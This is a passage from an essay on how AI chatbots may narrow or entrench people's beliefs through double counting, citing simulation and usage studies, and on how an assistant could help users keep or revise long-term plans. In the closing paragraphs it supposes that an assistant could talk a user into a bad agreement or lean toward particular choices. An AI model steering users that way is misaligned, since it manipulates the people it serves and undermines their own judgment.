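(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group never settles on the true value, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 people, any weights above 0.1 are enough. A chatbot with millions of users would seem to be far past this point, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model is also about matters of fact. Preferences between buses and parks may have no true value to miss, though people could still become more confident in them through the same double counting.

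The remaining evidence is suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an "authority" that summarised those people's own views. The people consulted the authority repeatedly, and their opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and nobody received new evidence.

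The researchers then analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users and measured how varied the concepts in their messages were. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People's messages to a chatbot are also a loose guide to their beliefs, because someone can start using it mainly for spreadsheets without her political views becoming narrower.

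Some later findings point the other way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed groups end up less polarised. This is a weaker counterexample, because a group whose members have all come to agree isn't polarised either.

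Double counting may also be partly fixable. In simulations reported in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeated an AI's earlier output had average errors and drift about 65% to 91% lower. The people were simulated, however, and a real user may not know where her opinion came from. The long-run effect is not yet known. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), it will depend on factors such as how many companies supply the models, how similar their answers are and how often people act on the advice.

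### Why people need some stability

People can still benefit from having settled preferences. A woman who trains as a nurse has to enrol, borrow money and arrange childcare years before she gets much in return. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so plans are useful only if people don't keep reconsidering them.

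Suppose an assistant asks her every month for three years whether nursing is still right for her, and each time there is a 5% chance that she quits because she has had a bad week. Her chance of finishing is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. If the monthly risk were 1%, her chance of finishing would be about 70%. Even an assistant that favored neither answer and asked only sensible questions could ruin a good plan by asking them too often.

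Short-term wants are another reason not to follow whatever a person says last. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it comes within reach. But they also cite research on the sunk cost effect, where people persist with a failing course because of what they have already put into it. An assistant that always defended the original plan would make this tendency worse.

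It would be better for the person to decide how firmly the assistant should hold her to a plan. The nursing student could ask it to raise the question once a year, or sooner if she injures her back or fails a placement. Its designers would then reward it for keeping to that agreement, whether or not she gave the same answer each time. The assistant could still talk her into a bad agreement, so researchers would need to check whether it leans toward particular agreements, for instance by randomising the lean.

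Alice also needs a way to cancel the rule she made. Her assistant could remind her of it if she asks for fast food at eleven at night, but if she asks a week later, after lunch, to drop the rule altogether, the assistant should probably do so. The week's wait works fairly well as a retest here, because a craving seldom lasts that long and a real change of mind usually does.
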